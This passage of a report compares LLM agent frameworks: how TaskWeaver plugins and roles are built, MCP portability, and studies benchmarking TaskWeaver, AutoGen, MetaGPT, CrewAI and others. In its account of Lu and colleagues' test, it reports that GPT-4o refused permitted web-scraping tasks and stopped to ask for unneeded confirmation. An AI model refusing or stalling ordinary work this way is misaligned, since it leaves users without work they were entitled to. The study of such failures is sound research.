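The model reads only the description in the YAML file, not the Python code. Microsoft's *Plugins In-Depth* warns that TaskWeaver doesn't check the two files against each other. If a developer renames "end" to "end_date" only in the Python file, generated code that uses the old name will crash, even though the model followed the description correctly. A wrong description of the result is more dangerous. If the YAML file lists sales in dollars but the function returns thousands of dollars, the code will run and the answer will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

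The plugin can keep data between calls, so here it opens the database connection on the first call and reuses it until the session ends. The database path is in the YAML file, so two plugins can share the same code. Microsoft's *Multiple YAML files to one Python implementation* gives the example of one database with merchandise sales and another with customer information. The model picks a database using only the plugins' names and descriptions, so these have to be clearly different.

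A description can also contain rules. According to the description in *sql_pull_data*, the YAML file of TaskWeaver's sample database plugin, the model should confirm with the user before pulling data unless the user has explicitly mentioned the database. The description also limits the data to anomaly detection. The first is a rule about order and the second is domain knowledge, and the model may ignore both.

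### Choosing plugins for a request

By default, the prompt for TaskWeaver's Code Generator describes every enabled plugin. With 60 plugins at 150 tokens each, the descriptions would take 9,000 tokens, more than the original GPT-4's context window could hold. A long list can also confuse the model.

Microsoft's *Auto Plugin Selection* describes an optional feature that shortens the list. TaskWeaver computes an embedding p_i for each plugin's name and description. When the Planner sends a request, TaskWeaver computes its embedding r and scores every plugin by cosine similarity:

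s_i = (r · p_i) / (|r| |p_i|)

TaskWeaver puts the three highest-scoring plugins into the prompt, which cuts the 9,000 tokens to 450. It also keeps any plugin that earlier code in the conversation used. The developer can change how many top-scoring plugins it includes.

In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the price of an Xbox. The feature always selects three plugins, so it picks the shopping search plugin and two irrelevant ones, the sample database plugin and a plugin that summarises papers. The example is also easy, because in the log the Planner had already named the shopping plugin in its request.

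Plugin selection is harder when the Planner merges several sub-tasks into one request. If the merged request needs four new plugins, the prompt will lack at least one. Selection doesn't change how the Planner works, so the Planner can ask for a plugin that is missing from the Code Generator's prompt. The developer also has to run a command to refresh the embeddings after adding or changing a plugin, or TaskWeaver won't start.

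### Examples and new roles

Developers can adapt TaskWeaver to their own way of working by writing example conversations. Microsoft's *Customizing Examples* describes two kinds. Planning examples, which only the Planner reads, show how to split a request and label the dependencies. Code examples, which only the Code Interpreter reads, show how to write code or handle an error, such as a missing file.

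For Amy, the business analyst, a planning example could show the Planner fetching the column names before calling her anomaly plugin. This makes that order more likely but doesn't guarantee it. To guarantee it, a developer can put both steps in one plugin, where Python runs them in sequence.

Developers can also write experiences by hand instead of saving them from a good conversation. Each role can have its own experience folder, which the developer sets in the project's configuration file (Li, *Experience Selection in TaskWeaver*).

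A new role in TaskWeaver needs a folder with two files. According to Microsoft's *Role* page, the Python file defines a class with a reply function, and the YAML file gives the role's name, the location of its class and a short introduction. TaskWeaver finds the class at runtime and puts the introduction in the Planner's prompt so the Planner can decide when to call the role. The developer also has to add the role to a list in the configuration file, and the folder and role names must match exactly.

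Many abilities could be either a plugin or a role. *Roles in TaskWeaver*, by Li and Zhang, discusses an agent that reads a manual and follows its instructions. If the reading step is a plugin, the Code Generator has to be called to write one obvious line of code. There is also little point in storing the result in a variable, because it is guidance for the agent. A role avoids the extra call. But roles exchange only text messages, and Li and Zhang recommend a plugin when the result is data that another step needs. By that test, query_sales should be a plugin.

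### The same four additions elsewhere

Adding a command to AutoGPT Classic required a Python function and an entry in the prompt's list of commands, and the model decided when to use it. Classic also had "plugins", a broader term there than in TaskWeaver. Packt's *Custom embedding and memory plugins* describes add-ons that replace the program's embedding method or memory, and presents GPT itself as a part users can swap.

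On the AutoGPT Platform, a developer writes a block in Python, and the user who builds the graph decides when it runs. A model decides this only if the user connects the block as a tool to a block such as the Smart Decision Maker.

AutoGen accepts an ordinary Python function as a tool. A new agent needs little more than a name, a backbone model and instructions. In a group chat, the manager's model decides when the new agent speaks, unless the developer fixes the order in code.

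In MetaGPT, a developer writes an action, a class that performs one piece of work, and assigns it to a role. The developer also chooses which documents the role subscribes to, which determines its place in the sequence. A security reviewer that subscribes to the Engineer's code starts when the code arrives, without a model having to choose the reviewer.

| Framework | Tool | Agent or role | Order of steps | Domain knowledge |
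|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | Python class and YAML file | Folder with two files, plus a configuration entry | Planning example, or one plugin that does several steps | Examples, experience, plugin descriptions |
| AutoGPT Classic | Python function and prompt entry | Sub-agents that the model starts | Text in the goals | Text in the goals |
| AutoGPT Platform | Python block | AI block with its own prompt | Connections on the canvas | Prompts in the AI blocks |
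| AutoGen | Python function | Agent with its own instructions | Code, or the manager's choice | Agents' instructions |
| MetaGPT | Action class | Role class with a prompt | Subscriptions | Role prompts and document formats |

The Platform's connections and MetaGPT's subscriptions apply on every run. A planning example or a sentence in AutoGPT Classic's goals only influences the model.

### One database function in three frameworks

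To add query_sales to **TaskWeaver**, a developer writes the two files shown earlier and, if plugin selection is on, runs the refresh command. By default, plugins run in the same container as the generated code, so query_sales can connect to a database server over the network but can't open a database file elsewhere on the user's computer.

**AutoGen** needs changes to only one file, the developer's own program:

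```python
def query_sales(start: str, end: str) -> str:
    """Return daily sales between two dates, written YYYY-MM-DD."""
    ...

analyst = AssistantAgent("analyst", model_client=client,
                         tools=[query_sales])
```

AutoGen builds the tool description from the function's name, argument types and opening comment. This keeps the description and the code in one place, although the comment can still be wrong. By default, the agent returns the tool's output as text, so it is better for a function that produces a long table to return a summary, or to save the table and return the file's name.

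Adding a block that queries a database to the **AutoGPT Platform** takes one new file if the database has no password. AutoGPT's *Build your own Blocks* explains that the Platform finds every block file in one folder of its source code when it starts. The file defines the block's inputs and outputs, its ID, a run function and a sample test. The test can replace the database call with a fixed answer, so it runs without a database.

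If the database needs a key, AutoGPT's recommended pattern involves five files:

1. the block itself
2. a file that defines the credentials
3. a file that describes the service for the settings page
4. the Platform's list of service names
5. an icon, without which the builder displays a broken image

The extra files let the Platform handle credentials for many users and pass the right key to the block when it runs. AutoGPT's *Block SDK Guide* adds a step that regenerates the documentation. Its sample code creates a new random ID every time the program sets up the block, but saved agents need a stable ID to refer to, so a developer should generate the ID once and write it into the file. A user still has to put the block on the canvas and connect it.

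### What the Model Context Protocol makes portable

The three versions of query_sales do the same work, but none of them fits the other frameworks without changes. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) calls this the "N x M" problem. If each of N applications needs its own connector to each of M tools, developers have to write N × M connectors. With a shared protocol, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of N + M. For five frameworks and 20 tools, that means 25 clients and servers instead of 100 connectors.

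Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a client in the framework to a server that provides tools. They exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions in another program. The client first asks for a list of tools and passes their names, descriptions and arguments to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which runs the function and returns the result.

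AutoGen's MCP client is a class called McpWorkbench. In an example from Microsoft's *autogen_ext.tools.mcp* documentation, a few lines of code start a web-fetching server, list its tools and call one of them. According to overctrl's *release notes* (2025), a copy of AutoGen's notes from April of that year, the workbench let AutoGen use servers whose tools share a session, such as a login. Earlier, AutoGen connected MCP tools through separate adapters.

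A developer could write query_sales once as an MCP server and reuse it in any framework that has an MCP client. A TaskWeaver plugin could call the server, but the developer would still have to write the plugin's YAML file.

MCP doesn't carry over the rest of a developer's work. MetaGPT's subscriptions, TaskWeaver's planning examples and the connections on AutoGPT's canvas have no equivalent in a tool call. Each framework still controls which tools the model is shown, whether a person has to approve a call, and whether the result becomes text or a variable. A tool's name and description may also need changing within a framework. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.tools.mcp._workbench* includes an option to replace them, for example by renaming "fetch" to "web_fetch".

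Agents are also becoming easier to move between frameworks. Microsoft Agent Framework supports MCP and Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents built with different software pass tasks to one another. Microsoft (2026) also describes "Toolboxes" in its Foundry service, which offer tools, skills and whole agents through a single MCP connection. A person or model must still decide when to give a moved agent work.

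MCP has brought its own problems. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) examined 399 GitHub discussions about it. In one case, the chat program LibreChat rejected a tool because its description was over 1,200 characters long. In another, prompts had grown to about 11,700 tokens, and MCP instructions took up 40% of them, or about 4,700 tokens on every call. Users also complained about insecure storage of credentials and about having to start a separate server for every client.

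### What developers complain about

The MCP discussions were part of a much larger collection that Wang and colleagues published in December 2025. They started with 1,575 agent projects on GitHub that had more than ten stars. After removing duplicates and empty posts, they had 8,710 discussion threads. They then used the projects' topic labels to pick ten frameworks and collected 11,910 threads about them. The ten include LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and BabyAGI, but not AutoGPT or TaskWeaver.

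GPT-4 summarised the 8,710 threads, and Wang and colleagues sorted the problems into four groups:

| Type of problem | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 35% | An agent that doesn't stop |
| Tools | 25.6% | API limits, permission errors |
| Versions | 23.5% | Two packages that need different versions of a third |
| Performance | 16.0% | Lost conversation history, slow replies |

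These figures come from the detailed results. The paper's introduction gives different ones, including 14% for tools and 25% for performance. The detailed figures are more credible because the last three leave 34.8% for logic, which matches Wang and colleagues' description of "more than one-third". Failures to stop a task properly alone make up 21.6% of all problems.

The percentages describe what people wrote about, not how often the frameworks fail. A framework with many users will get many complaints, and people whose agents work have less reason to post. The classification also relied heavily on a language model, and Wang and colleagues checked 500 of the summaries (about 6%) by hand.

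To compare the frameworks, two researchers independently labelled a sample of threads and agreed well (a Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But LangChain has 6,006 of the 11,910 threads, while MetaGPT has 312 and CrewAI 224, so the judgements about the smaller frameworks rest on far fewer threads.

The effort of learning a framework came up in 18.7% of the discussions. Wang and colleagues conclude that LangChain and CrewAI are easiest for beginners and have excellent documentation, but they also call LangChain's learning curve steep and CrewAI's documentation insufficient. They find AutoGen easy to start with, thanks to clear documentation and over 200 worked notebooks, but harder once a developer needs close control over the conversation. About 31% of projects had trouble connecting custom tools to AutoGen, although the paper doesn't make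 clear which projects were counted. MetaGPT was hard to learn, partly because its architecture kept changing.

The study also reports that 96% of the most-starred projects combine two or more frameworks, which would make portable tools very valuable. That figure is hard to reconcile with the study's table, where the ten frameworks appear only 199 times across all 1,575 projects. The 96% may include other software or come from a different way of counting.

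Wang and colleagues rate AutoGen and LangChain as the hardest to maintain. The evidence here is stronger because it includes specific changes that can be checked. LangChain's move to a new version of Pydantic, a library that checks data types, broke many builds. AutoGen 0.4 introduced an architecture incompatible with version 0.2 and a new format for defining tools, and the move split its community across several packages. Less than a year later, Microsoft replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework.

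A developer who had written query_sales inside AutoGen 0.2 would have had to adapt it for both moves. An MCP server could have stayed the same, and only the code that connects to it would have changed. The developer would still have had to move the agents' instructions and turn order by hand.

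## What have tests of the named frameworks found?

The AutoGPT tests on shopping and household chores and the TaskWeaver designers' own tests each compared backbone models within a single framework. To compare the frameworks themselves, researchers have to run several of them with the same model. A few groups have done this since 2023, but they differ in what else they kept the same.

### AutoGPT and AutoGen on maths problems

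In 2023 Wu and colleagues tested AutoGen against five other systems, all running on GPT-4. They gave every system three attempts at each of two problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| System | Simplify a fraction with square roots | Number theory problem |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT with Code Interpreter | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| ChatGPT with Wolfram Alpha | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
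| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LangChain's ReAct agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Multi-Agent Debate | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

AutoGPT failed on both problems because the model wrote Python code without a print statement and so received no result. In one published transcript, Wu and colleagues started AutoGPT with only the purpose "solve math problems", from which it generated the name MathSolverGPT and a set of goals. In the first cycle the model output a request for a specific problem but no command, so the tester typed in the fraction. The model's first program crashed because it called math.simplify, a function that doesn't exist. The tester gave up when the model still hadn't printed a result after two turns.

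The gap between the two frameworks may be due to one instruction in AutoGen's standard prompt, which tells the model to use the print function for its output. AutoGPT's prompt apparently had no such line. Wu and colleagues wrote that they left AutoGPT out of their larger test partly because it couldn't access the results of the code it ran. That claim is too strong, because the error message from the crash did reach the model in their own transcript. On the 5,000 problems in the larger test, AutoGen scored 69.48% and GPT-4 alone scored 55.18%, which is evidence for letting a model run code but not for choosing AutoGen over AutoGPT.

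Wu and colleagues also tested the systems on a problem that none had solved alone, with a person giving each the same prepared hints. AutoGen solved it in all three attempts, and the two ChatGPT products each solved it in two. AutoGPT failed all three, once with a wrong equation and twice because of errors in running code.

They had even less success with MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks such as expanding a section of a page and clicking a button. A two-agent AutoGen system solved 52.8% of these, 3.6 points behind a method designed for the benchmark. AutoGPT has no score because it took its goals in ordinary language, and Wu and colleagues found it hard to convey the benchmark's rules that way and saw no clear way to extend the program. But Yang and colleagues had already solved the same problem for WebShop and ALFWorld by turning each permitted action into a command and adding a few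 examples, so adapting AutoGPT was possible, though harder than adapting AutoGen.

The comparison used the same model and number of attempts for each system, but it did not control for the testers' familiarity with them. The testers had designed AutoGen themselves, and they ran AutoGPT in its default setup.

Wu and colleagues tested their own system, AutoGen, on ALFWorld with and without a third agent. With two agents, one choosing actions and one carrying them out, it won 54% of the games, the same as ReAct. Adding a "grounding" agent raised this to 69%. This agent supplied common-sense facts at the start of a game and whenever the first agent gave the same output three times in a row. The facts addressed common mistakes, such as the first agent confusing finding an object with picking it up. Wu and colleagues wrote them after studying failed games, so the gain may come from the facts themselves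 rather than from adding an agent. They didn't test whether putting the same text in the first agent's prompt would have worked as well.

### TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen on 34 tasks

Lu and colleagues tested three frameworks built by others, TaskWeaver, MetaGPT 0.8.1 and AutoGen 0.2.36, on 34 programming tasks. They ran each one first with GPT-4o and then with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The tasks came from GitHub, Stack Overflow and DABench, a collection of data questions that TaskWeaver's designers had also used. Every framework received requests in the same template, with the same description, instructions, constraints and environment details. Each kept its own prompts, roles and way of working, because Lu and colleagues wanted to compare these. A run succeeded only if its output matched the correct answer exactly.

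The published percentages imply 12 web-crawling tasks, 18 data-analysis tasks and four file operations, and these numbers of solved tasks:

| Framework | Backbone model | Web crawling (12) | Data analysis (18) | File operations (4) | All (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | GPT-4o | 2 | 12 | 3 | 17 (50%) |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4o | 4 | 10 | 2 | 16 (47%) |
| AutoGen | GPT-4o | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 (38%) |
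| TaskWeaver | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 (59%) |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4o mini | 3 | 12 | 2 | 17 (50%) |
| AutoGen | GPT-4o mini | 5 | 8 | 4 | 17 (50%) |

TaskWeaver came first with both models, but it led by one task with one model and three with the other, too few out of 34 to rank the frameworks. Lu and colleagues write that MetaGPT "excels" in web crawling with GPT-4o, but it led by only two tasks, and that lead disappears with GPT-4o mini. The overall success rate of about half also depends on the choice of tasks, because they dropped any that no agent could at least partly solve.

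TaskWeaver scored 12 out of 18 (0.67) on data analysis in Lu and colleagues' test, lower than the 0.88 its designers reported for DABench with the older GPT-4. The designers used far more cases and scored them differently. Their simulated user could also answer the Planner's questions, whereas a question to the user ended the attempt in Lu and colleagues' automated test.

This probably explains part of their most surprising result, that the smaller model did better: across the three frameworks, GPT-4o mini solved 54 tasks and GPT-4o solved 46. Lu and colleagues attribute this to "overthinking". In the logs, GPT-4o wrote valid plans but then stopped, either to ask for extra confirmation or because its safety training led it to refuse web scraping. The results by task type fit this account fairly well. GPT-4o mini solved six more tasks in web crawling and three more in file operations, but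 one fewer in data analysis. All of the web crawling gain came from TaskWeaver and AutoGen, while MetaGPT solved one task fewer than with GPT-4o.

"Overthinking" is a misleading name for this, because neither refusing nor asking for confirmation is a reasoning error. A person using TaskWeaver could have answered the question in a few seconds. The result therefore shows how the two models behaved when nobody was there to reply, and a different instruction in the prompt might have reversed it.

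Lu and colleagues also varied the number of iterations TaskWeaver could use. It solved no tasks within two iterations, improved quickly between three and ten, and gained very little after that. The failure within two iterations would fit with TaskWeaver needing three model calls even for a one-step plan.

### Why the runs failed

The 34 tasks, three frameworks and two models gave 204 runs, of which 104 failed. Three of the paper's authors read the logs separately and then discussed them until they agreed on 19 causes. They grouped the causes by the phase in which the run went wrong:

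| Phase | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Planning | Steps that don't suit the task; repeating a failed step without learning from it; steps that the other agents can't carry out |
| Execution | Not using an available tool; code with syntax errors, wrong behaviour, wrong API parameters or a different goal; a missing package or file |
| Response | Losing part of the conversation when the context overflows; an answer in the wrong format; reaching the limit on rounds |

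In one case presented as typical of the planning phase, the user asked the agent to check for a linear relationship in some data. The planner stopped to ask whether it should use linear analysis, although the request already said so.

In the execution case, the agent had to count the functions listed on a web page. Its code counted every "dl" HTML element, but that site used "dl" for other lists as well as functions. The program ran without an error and gave a wrong number. An agent that relies on error messages can't catch this kind of mistake, so neither TaskWeaver's three rewrites nor MetaGPT's retries would help.

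In the response case, the agent requested a column by name and got an error because the name in the file contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty table, and kept failing until it reached the limit. Printing the column names once would have shown the extra space. TaskWeaver's two-phase planning has a label for this situation, "interactive dependency", but the label only helps if the model identifies the need to inspect the data.

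Lu and colleagues recommend planners that learn from feedback and a controller that stops a run early when the same error keeps recurring. The controller adds more, because all three frameworks already feed errors back to the model. It resembles the "watchdog" in later versions of AutoGPT Classic.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures on a larger scale. They collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and AG2, a fork of AutoGen that some of its original developers maintain. AutoGPT and TaskWeaver were not among the seven. Human experts read about 150 of the traces and drew up a list of 14 failure modes in three categories:

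| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

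Lu and colleagues settled their labels by discussion, whereas Cemri and colleagues measured agreement between independent annotators and found a Cohen's κ of 0.88. A language model then labelled the full collection, with a κ of 0.77 against the human labels. On systems and benchmarks not used to draw up the list, κ was 0.79. These values are high, so the categories are clear enough for different readers to apply consistently.

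Researchers can agree on what happened in a trace and still disagree about why. Cemri and colleagues classify repeated steps as a system design problem, but Xiao blamed the same behaviour in AutoGPT mainly on the model. Both could be right, since a better model would repeat itself less and a better framework would detect the repetition. Telling the two causes apart requires a test that changes only the model or only the framework.

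The seven systems in a study by Cemri and colleagues failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing these rates because the systems ran on different benchmarks. They used the same labelling method for every system, so the study is useful for seeing how multi-agent systems fail, but not for deciding which one is best.

### One fixed model, nine frameworks

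In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the framework by keeping the model and task the same in each experiment and changing one part of the design at a time. They tested AutoGen, in the rewritten version 0.7.5, but not AutoGPT, TaskWeaver or MetaGPT.

Their first test asked every framework "What is 2+2?" 50 times, using GPT-4o mini. The question needs no planning, tools or memory, so any extra time should come from the framework. They also split the total into time spent waiting for the model and time spent on everything else:

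| System | Median time | Time outside the model call |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call to the model | 495 ms | none |
| OpenAgents | 527 ms | 0.06 ms |
| LangGraph | 548 ms | 1.7 ms |
| CrewAI | 741 ms | 16.5 ms |
| Agno | 902 ms | 365 ms |
| AutoGen | 964 ms | 5.9 ms |
| OpenAI's agent kit | 1,275 ms | 20.8 ms |
| Concordia | 30,564 ms | 28,643 ms |

AutoGen's own code took only about 4 ms longer than LangGraph's (last column). The rest of the large gap between them in the middle column is time spent waiting for the same model to answer the same trivial question, with prompts of 14 tokens in LangGraph and 26 in AutoGen. The difference in waiting time could come from how each framework connects to OpenAI's service, or how busy that service was at the time. Orogat and colleagues attribute the differences in overhead to the frameworks' internal workings, but their own breakdown supports this only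 for Agno and Concordia.

Concordia, a framework for social simulations, took about 60 times as long as a direct call. Its "game master" is a model that interprets each agent's action and narrates the result. Orogat and colleagues built a bare version of the same design in which ordinary code did the game master's job, and it answered in 522 ms, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation. The test used arithmetic, which doesn't need the narration that simulations do, so the 60-fold figure highlighted in the paper's summary is of little use to someone choosing between LangGraph and AutoGen.

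A framework's design can affect how many model calls and tokens a task uses. In a trip-planning example with the same four roles, tools and model, LangGraph used four model calls and 138 input tokens, while CrewAI used seven calls and 2,677 input tokens. The developer had drawn the LangGraph graph and placed the tools in it, whereas CrewAI has a planner delegate to the other roles. CrewAI also attaches its tools to agents, so each specialist needs a second call to read what its tool returned.

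When an agent has a tool, the model still chooses whether to call it. When a LangGraph prompt described the search tool as optional, GPT-4o mini never called it and produced no valid plan. When the prompt named the tool as the way to get prices, GPT-4o mini used it and finished. Claude Opus 5 used the tool with either wording.

### Memory, planning and coordination with a fixed model

For memory, Orogat and colleagues used a benchmark that tests four abilities: finding facts, understanding long texts, learning during a session and replacing outdated facts. All the frameworks ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Overall scores out of 100 were low:

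- LangGraph scored 23.8 when it retrieved records by similarity, and between 12.8 and 23.3 when it also kept recent history in the prompt.
- OpenAI's agent kit, which only keeps recent history, rose from 6.1 with the smallest window to 20.6 with the largest.
- CrewAI, which retrieves records, scored 13.5.
- Agno, which keeps history, scored 12.5.

On finding facts alone, LangGraph scored highest when it combined the two methods, at 44.9 compared with 33.2 for retrieval. Orogat and colleagues conclude that the memory's architecture determines what an agent can recall, but how well a framework implements its memory seems to matter at least as much as the type. CrewAI and LangGraph both retrieve records but finished ten points apart, while CrewAI and Agno use opposite methods and finished one point apart.

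The choice of model also affected scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced gpt-oss-20b, the score of LangGraph's retrieval version rose from 23.8 to 30.8, higher than any framework had scored with the smaller model. The gains came from understanding long texts and learning during the session, while its score for finding facts hardly changed. No framework was good at replacing outdated facts, because all of them add new records and never revise old ones. Every score was below 5 on questions that needed several updated facts at once.

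The planning test compared three ways of answering questions: no plan, a free-form plan that the same model wrote first, and CrewAI's planning feature, which requires the plan in a fixed format. On 100 problems from MATH, the accuracy was:

| Backbone model | No plan | Free-form plan | CrewAI's plan | Replies that broke CrewAI's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 9% | 13% | 4% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 76% | 48% | 49% |
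| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 84% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 94% | 93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses to formatting, since CrewAI can't read a plan that breaks its format, even if the reasoning is good. That is plausible for gpt-oss-20b, but it can't explain why GPT-4.1 lost 26 points, because that model never broke the format. Something else about CrewAI's planning step must have hurt GPT-4.1, perhaps the way the framework adds the plan to the task.

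With the two newest models, planning no longer lowers accuracy, but it still slows them down. CrewAI's planning made Opus 5 between 9 and 15 times slower across the three sets of questions, with no gain in accuracy. These were short questions that the models could already answer. A plan might help with longer work, such as software engineering, which Orogat and colleagues leave for future study.

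In the coordination tests, 4 to 100 agents worked on a shared problem, and each could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network. Some problems were local, such as choosing a colour that differs from the neighbours' colours. With 100 agents, most networks solved between 81% and 98% of the colouring problem. Getting the whole group to agree on a single value was much harder. Only a network in which every agent could talk to every other did so consistently, and it took three rounds regardless of group size. With 100 agents, it used about 2.6 million tokens, compared with 10.7 million for one of the sparse networks that never agreed.

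Orogat and colleagues built these networks with their own software, so no framework's score depends on the networks. Developers can still apply the result. A chain of roles such as MetaGPT's passes documents along efficiently, but it would be a poor way to get a large group of agents to agree.

Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once, except in the 50 timing trials and the planning test, which they repeated five times on four of the models. Accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points across the repeats, so gaps of ten points or more between planning methods are unlikely to be noise. The one-point gap between CrewAI's and Agno's memory scores could be noise.

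### AutoGPT and TaskWeaver with newer models

Two 2026 studies test AutoGPT or TaskWeaver with GPT-5 series models. Stronger models have appeared since, but both studies are far more recent than the tests with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

*Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 frameworks on GPT-5.2, including AutoGPT, TaskWeaver, AutoGen and MetaGPT. It is the only one of these comparisons to include all four. Each framework ran the same pair of agents, one to answer a question and one to check the answer, with identical roles, prompts, web search tool and token limits, and with the model's randomness set to zero. The questions came from BBH (27 kinds of reasoning puzzle), GSM8K (school maths problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

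Nineteen frameworks finished all three sets. Twelve of them performed almost identically, with average accuracy between 74.6% and 75.9%, taking four to six seconds and costing less than a fifth of a cent per question. With the model, prompts and roles fixed, the choice among those 12 changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The large differences came from runs that got out of control. Camel still hadn't finished BBH after 11 days because its context kept growing. Upsonic cost $1,434 in one day because it failed to extract answers from the model's replies and kept retrying. AutoGen and Mastra used up their API quotas on exchanges between agents that made the prompts longer without improving the answers. Rasheed and colleagues attribute these failures to memory, retries and context handling, and recommend choosing a framework based on how it manages them. Their advice is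 consistent with how quickly token use grows when an agent resends its whole history at every step. Neither AutoGPT nor TaskWeaver is among the cases they single out.

Rasheed and colleagues' explanation of the maths results is less convincing. The frameworks averaged 89.8% on BBH and 89.56% on ARC but only 44.35% on GSM8K. Rasheed and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's weakness in multi-step calculation. But in tests by Orogat and colleagues, the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 86.5% on GSM8K without any plan. The GPT-5.6 models scored over 96%. GPT-5.2 can't be that bad at school arithmetic. The set-up is a likelier cause, perhaps the limit of 1,200 tokens per answer or the way the program read the final number.

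The study also tests little of what makes TaskWeaver or AutoGPT distinctive. A short puzzle has no large table to keep in memory and no series of actions to plan, and the study uses the same pair of agents in each framework instead of the framework's usual way of working. The result helps compare the frameworks' overhead and reliability, but not how well they analyse data.

Smaller comparisons of AutoGPT with other frameworks have had mixed results. *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents* (2026) introduces a rival, AgentForge, and reports that AutoGPT completed 70.5% to 82.3% of its attempts on four kinds of task. AgentForge's designers ran that test themselves, and their error margins are about 50% wider than 50 trials should produce. Rasheed and colleagues also summarise a study by Serafim and Mariama, who compared AutoGPT, AutoGen, Dify and Semantic Kernel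 at writing summaries. Dify's summaries scored highest, while AutoGPT was slower and its agents communicated less efficiently.

In *ADK Arena*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model do the developer's work. For each of 51 Python frameworks, a coding agent read the documentation and source code, wrote an agent with the framework and repaired it until it passed a series of checks or five minutes ran out. They did this once with GPT-5.4 as the developer and once with Claude Opus 4.6. They then tested all the resulting agents on 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks, using the same small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, to run them. AutoGPT is missing, probably because the study excluded finished agent applications and no-code platforms.

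Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks solved, first by the agent that GPT-5.4 wrote and then by the agent that Opus 4.6 wrote. A dash means there was no working agent or no recorded result.

| Framework | SWE-bench (software bugs) | τ²-bench (conversations with tools) | MCP-Atlas (several tools at once) | Terminal-Bench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | – / – | 32 / 68 | – / – | – / – |
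| MetaGPT | 0 / – | 68 / 0 | – / – | 0 / – |
| AutoGen | 34 / 40 | 14 / 70 | – / 46 | 0 / 48 |
| AG2 | 0 / 48 | 60 / 54 | 0 / 62 | 6 / 60 |
| LangGraph | 0 / 26 | 0 / 66 | – / 46 | 16 / 36 |
| CrewAI | 30 / 46 | 44 / 0 | – / 30 | 0 / 56 |

TaskWeaver produced a working agent on only one benchmark, τ²-bench, where an agent has to talk to a user and call the right tools. Its better agent solved 68% of the tasks, compared with a median of 64% for all agents that ran there. Five ready-made coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, solved 46% to 48% of the same tasks with the same small model. However, those agents are general-purpose, while a developer model had written the TaskWeaver agent only for this benchmark.

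The two scores within a cell often differ more than the scores of different frameworks do. MetaGPT's agents scored 68% and 0% on τ²-bench with the same backbone model and tasks. On average, the agents that Opus 4.6 wrote solved 41% of their tasks, and those that GPT-5.4 wrote solved 22%. Huang and colleagues attributed the gap to the agents' code. GPT-5.4 often wrote an agent that called the model once and returned the reply, while Opus 4.6 more often connected the tools and let the agent work through several turns.

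TaskWeaver's 32% and 68% therefore come from two different programs, each written with TaskWeaver by a developer that had five minutes to learn it. Someone who knew the framework well could have done better than either.

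## Does planning at run time do better than a fixed workflow?

Planning at run time has done clearly better than a fixed workflow when one step turns up something that changes the next, as in debugging. It has brought little or no gain in accuracy on tasks whose steps a developer could have listed in advance. Few tests isolate the effect of planning at run time, and most of those that do come from the designers of a planning system.

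A fixed workflow needs no model calls to decide what comes next, handles similar requests the same way, and lets a developer test every route through it. A well-known example from 2024 is Agentless, which repaired software bugs by always locating the faulty code, writing several candidate patches, and testing them to choose one. Although its model never chose the next step, it outscored the open-source agents of its time on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

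A fixed workflow can fail on requests its author didn't foresee. The workflow for the company note, for example, starts from the annual report, so it fails for a company that doesn't publish one. A planning model could look for press interviews or court filings instead. But it uses tokens on planning, may handle the same request differently from one run to the next, and can make a bad early choice that spoils the later steps.

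### A break-even condition

Suppose a fixed workflow can handle a share c of the requests it receives. It succeeds on a share s of those and fails on all the others, so its overall success rate is c × s. If a planning model succeeds on a share d of all requests, the fixed workflow solves more of them when

c × s > d

The planner's rate d is itself an average. Let d_in be its success rate on the requests that the fixed workflow covers, and d_out its rate on the rest. Then d = c·d_in + (1 − c)·d_out, and the condition becomes

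c(s − d_in) > (1 − c)·d_out

A fixed workflow has a higher overall success rate than a run-time planner only if it gains more on familiar requests than it loses on unfamiliar ones, so it has to do better than the planner on familiar requests.

Take s = 0.90, d_in = 0.80 and d_out = 0.60, which are invented figures. The fixed workflow then needs to cover more than six sevenths of the requests, or about 86%:

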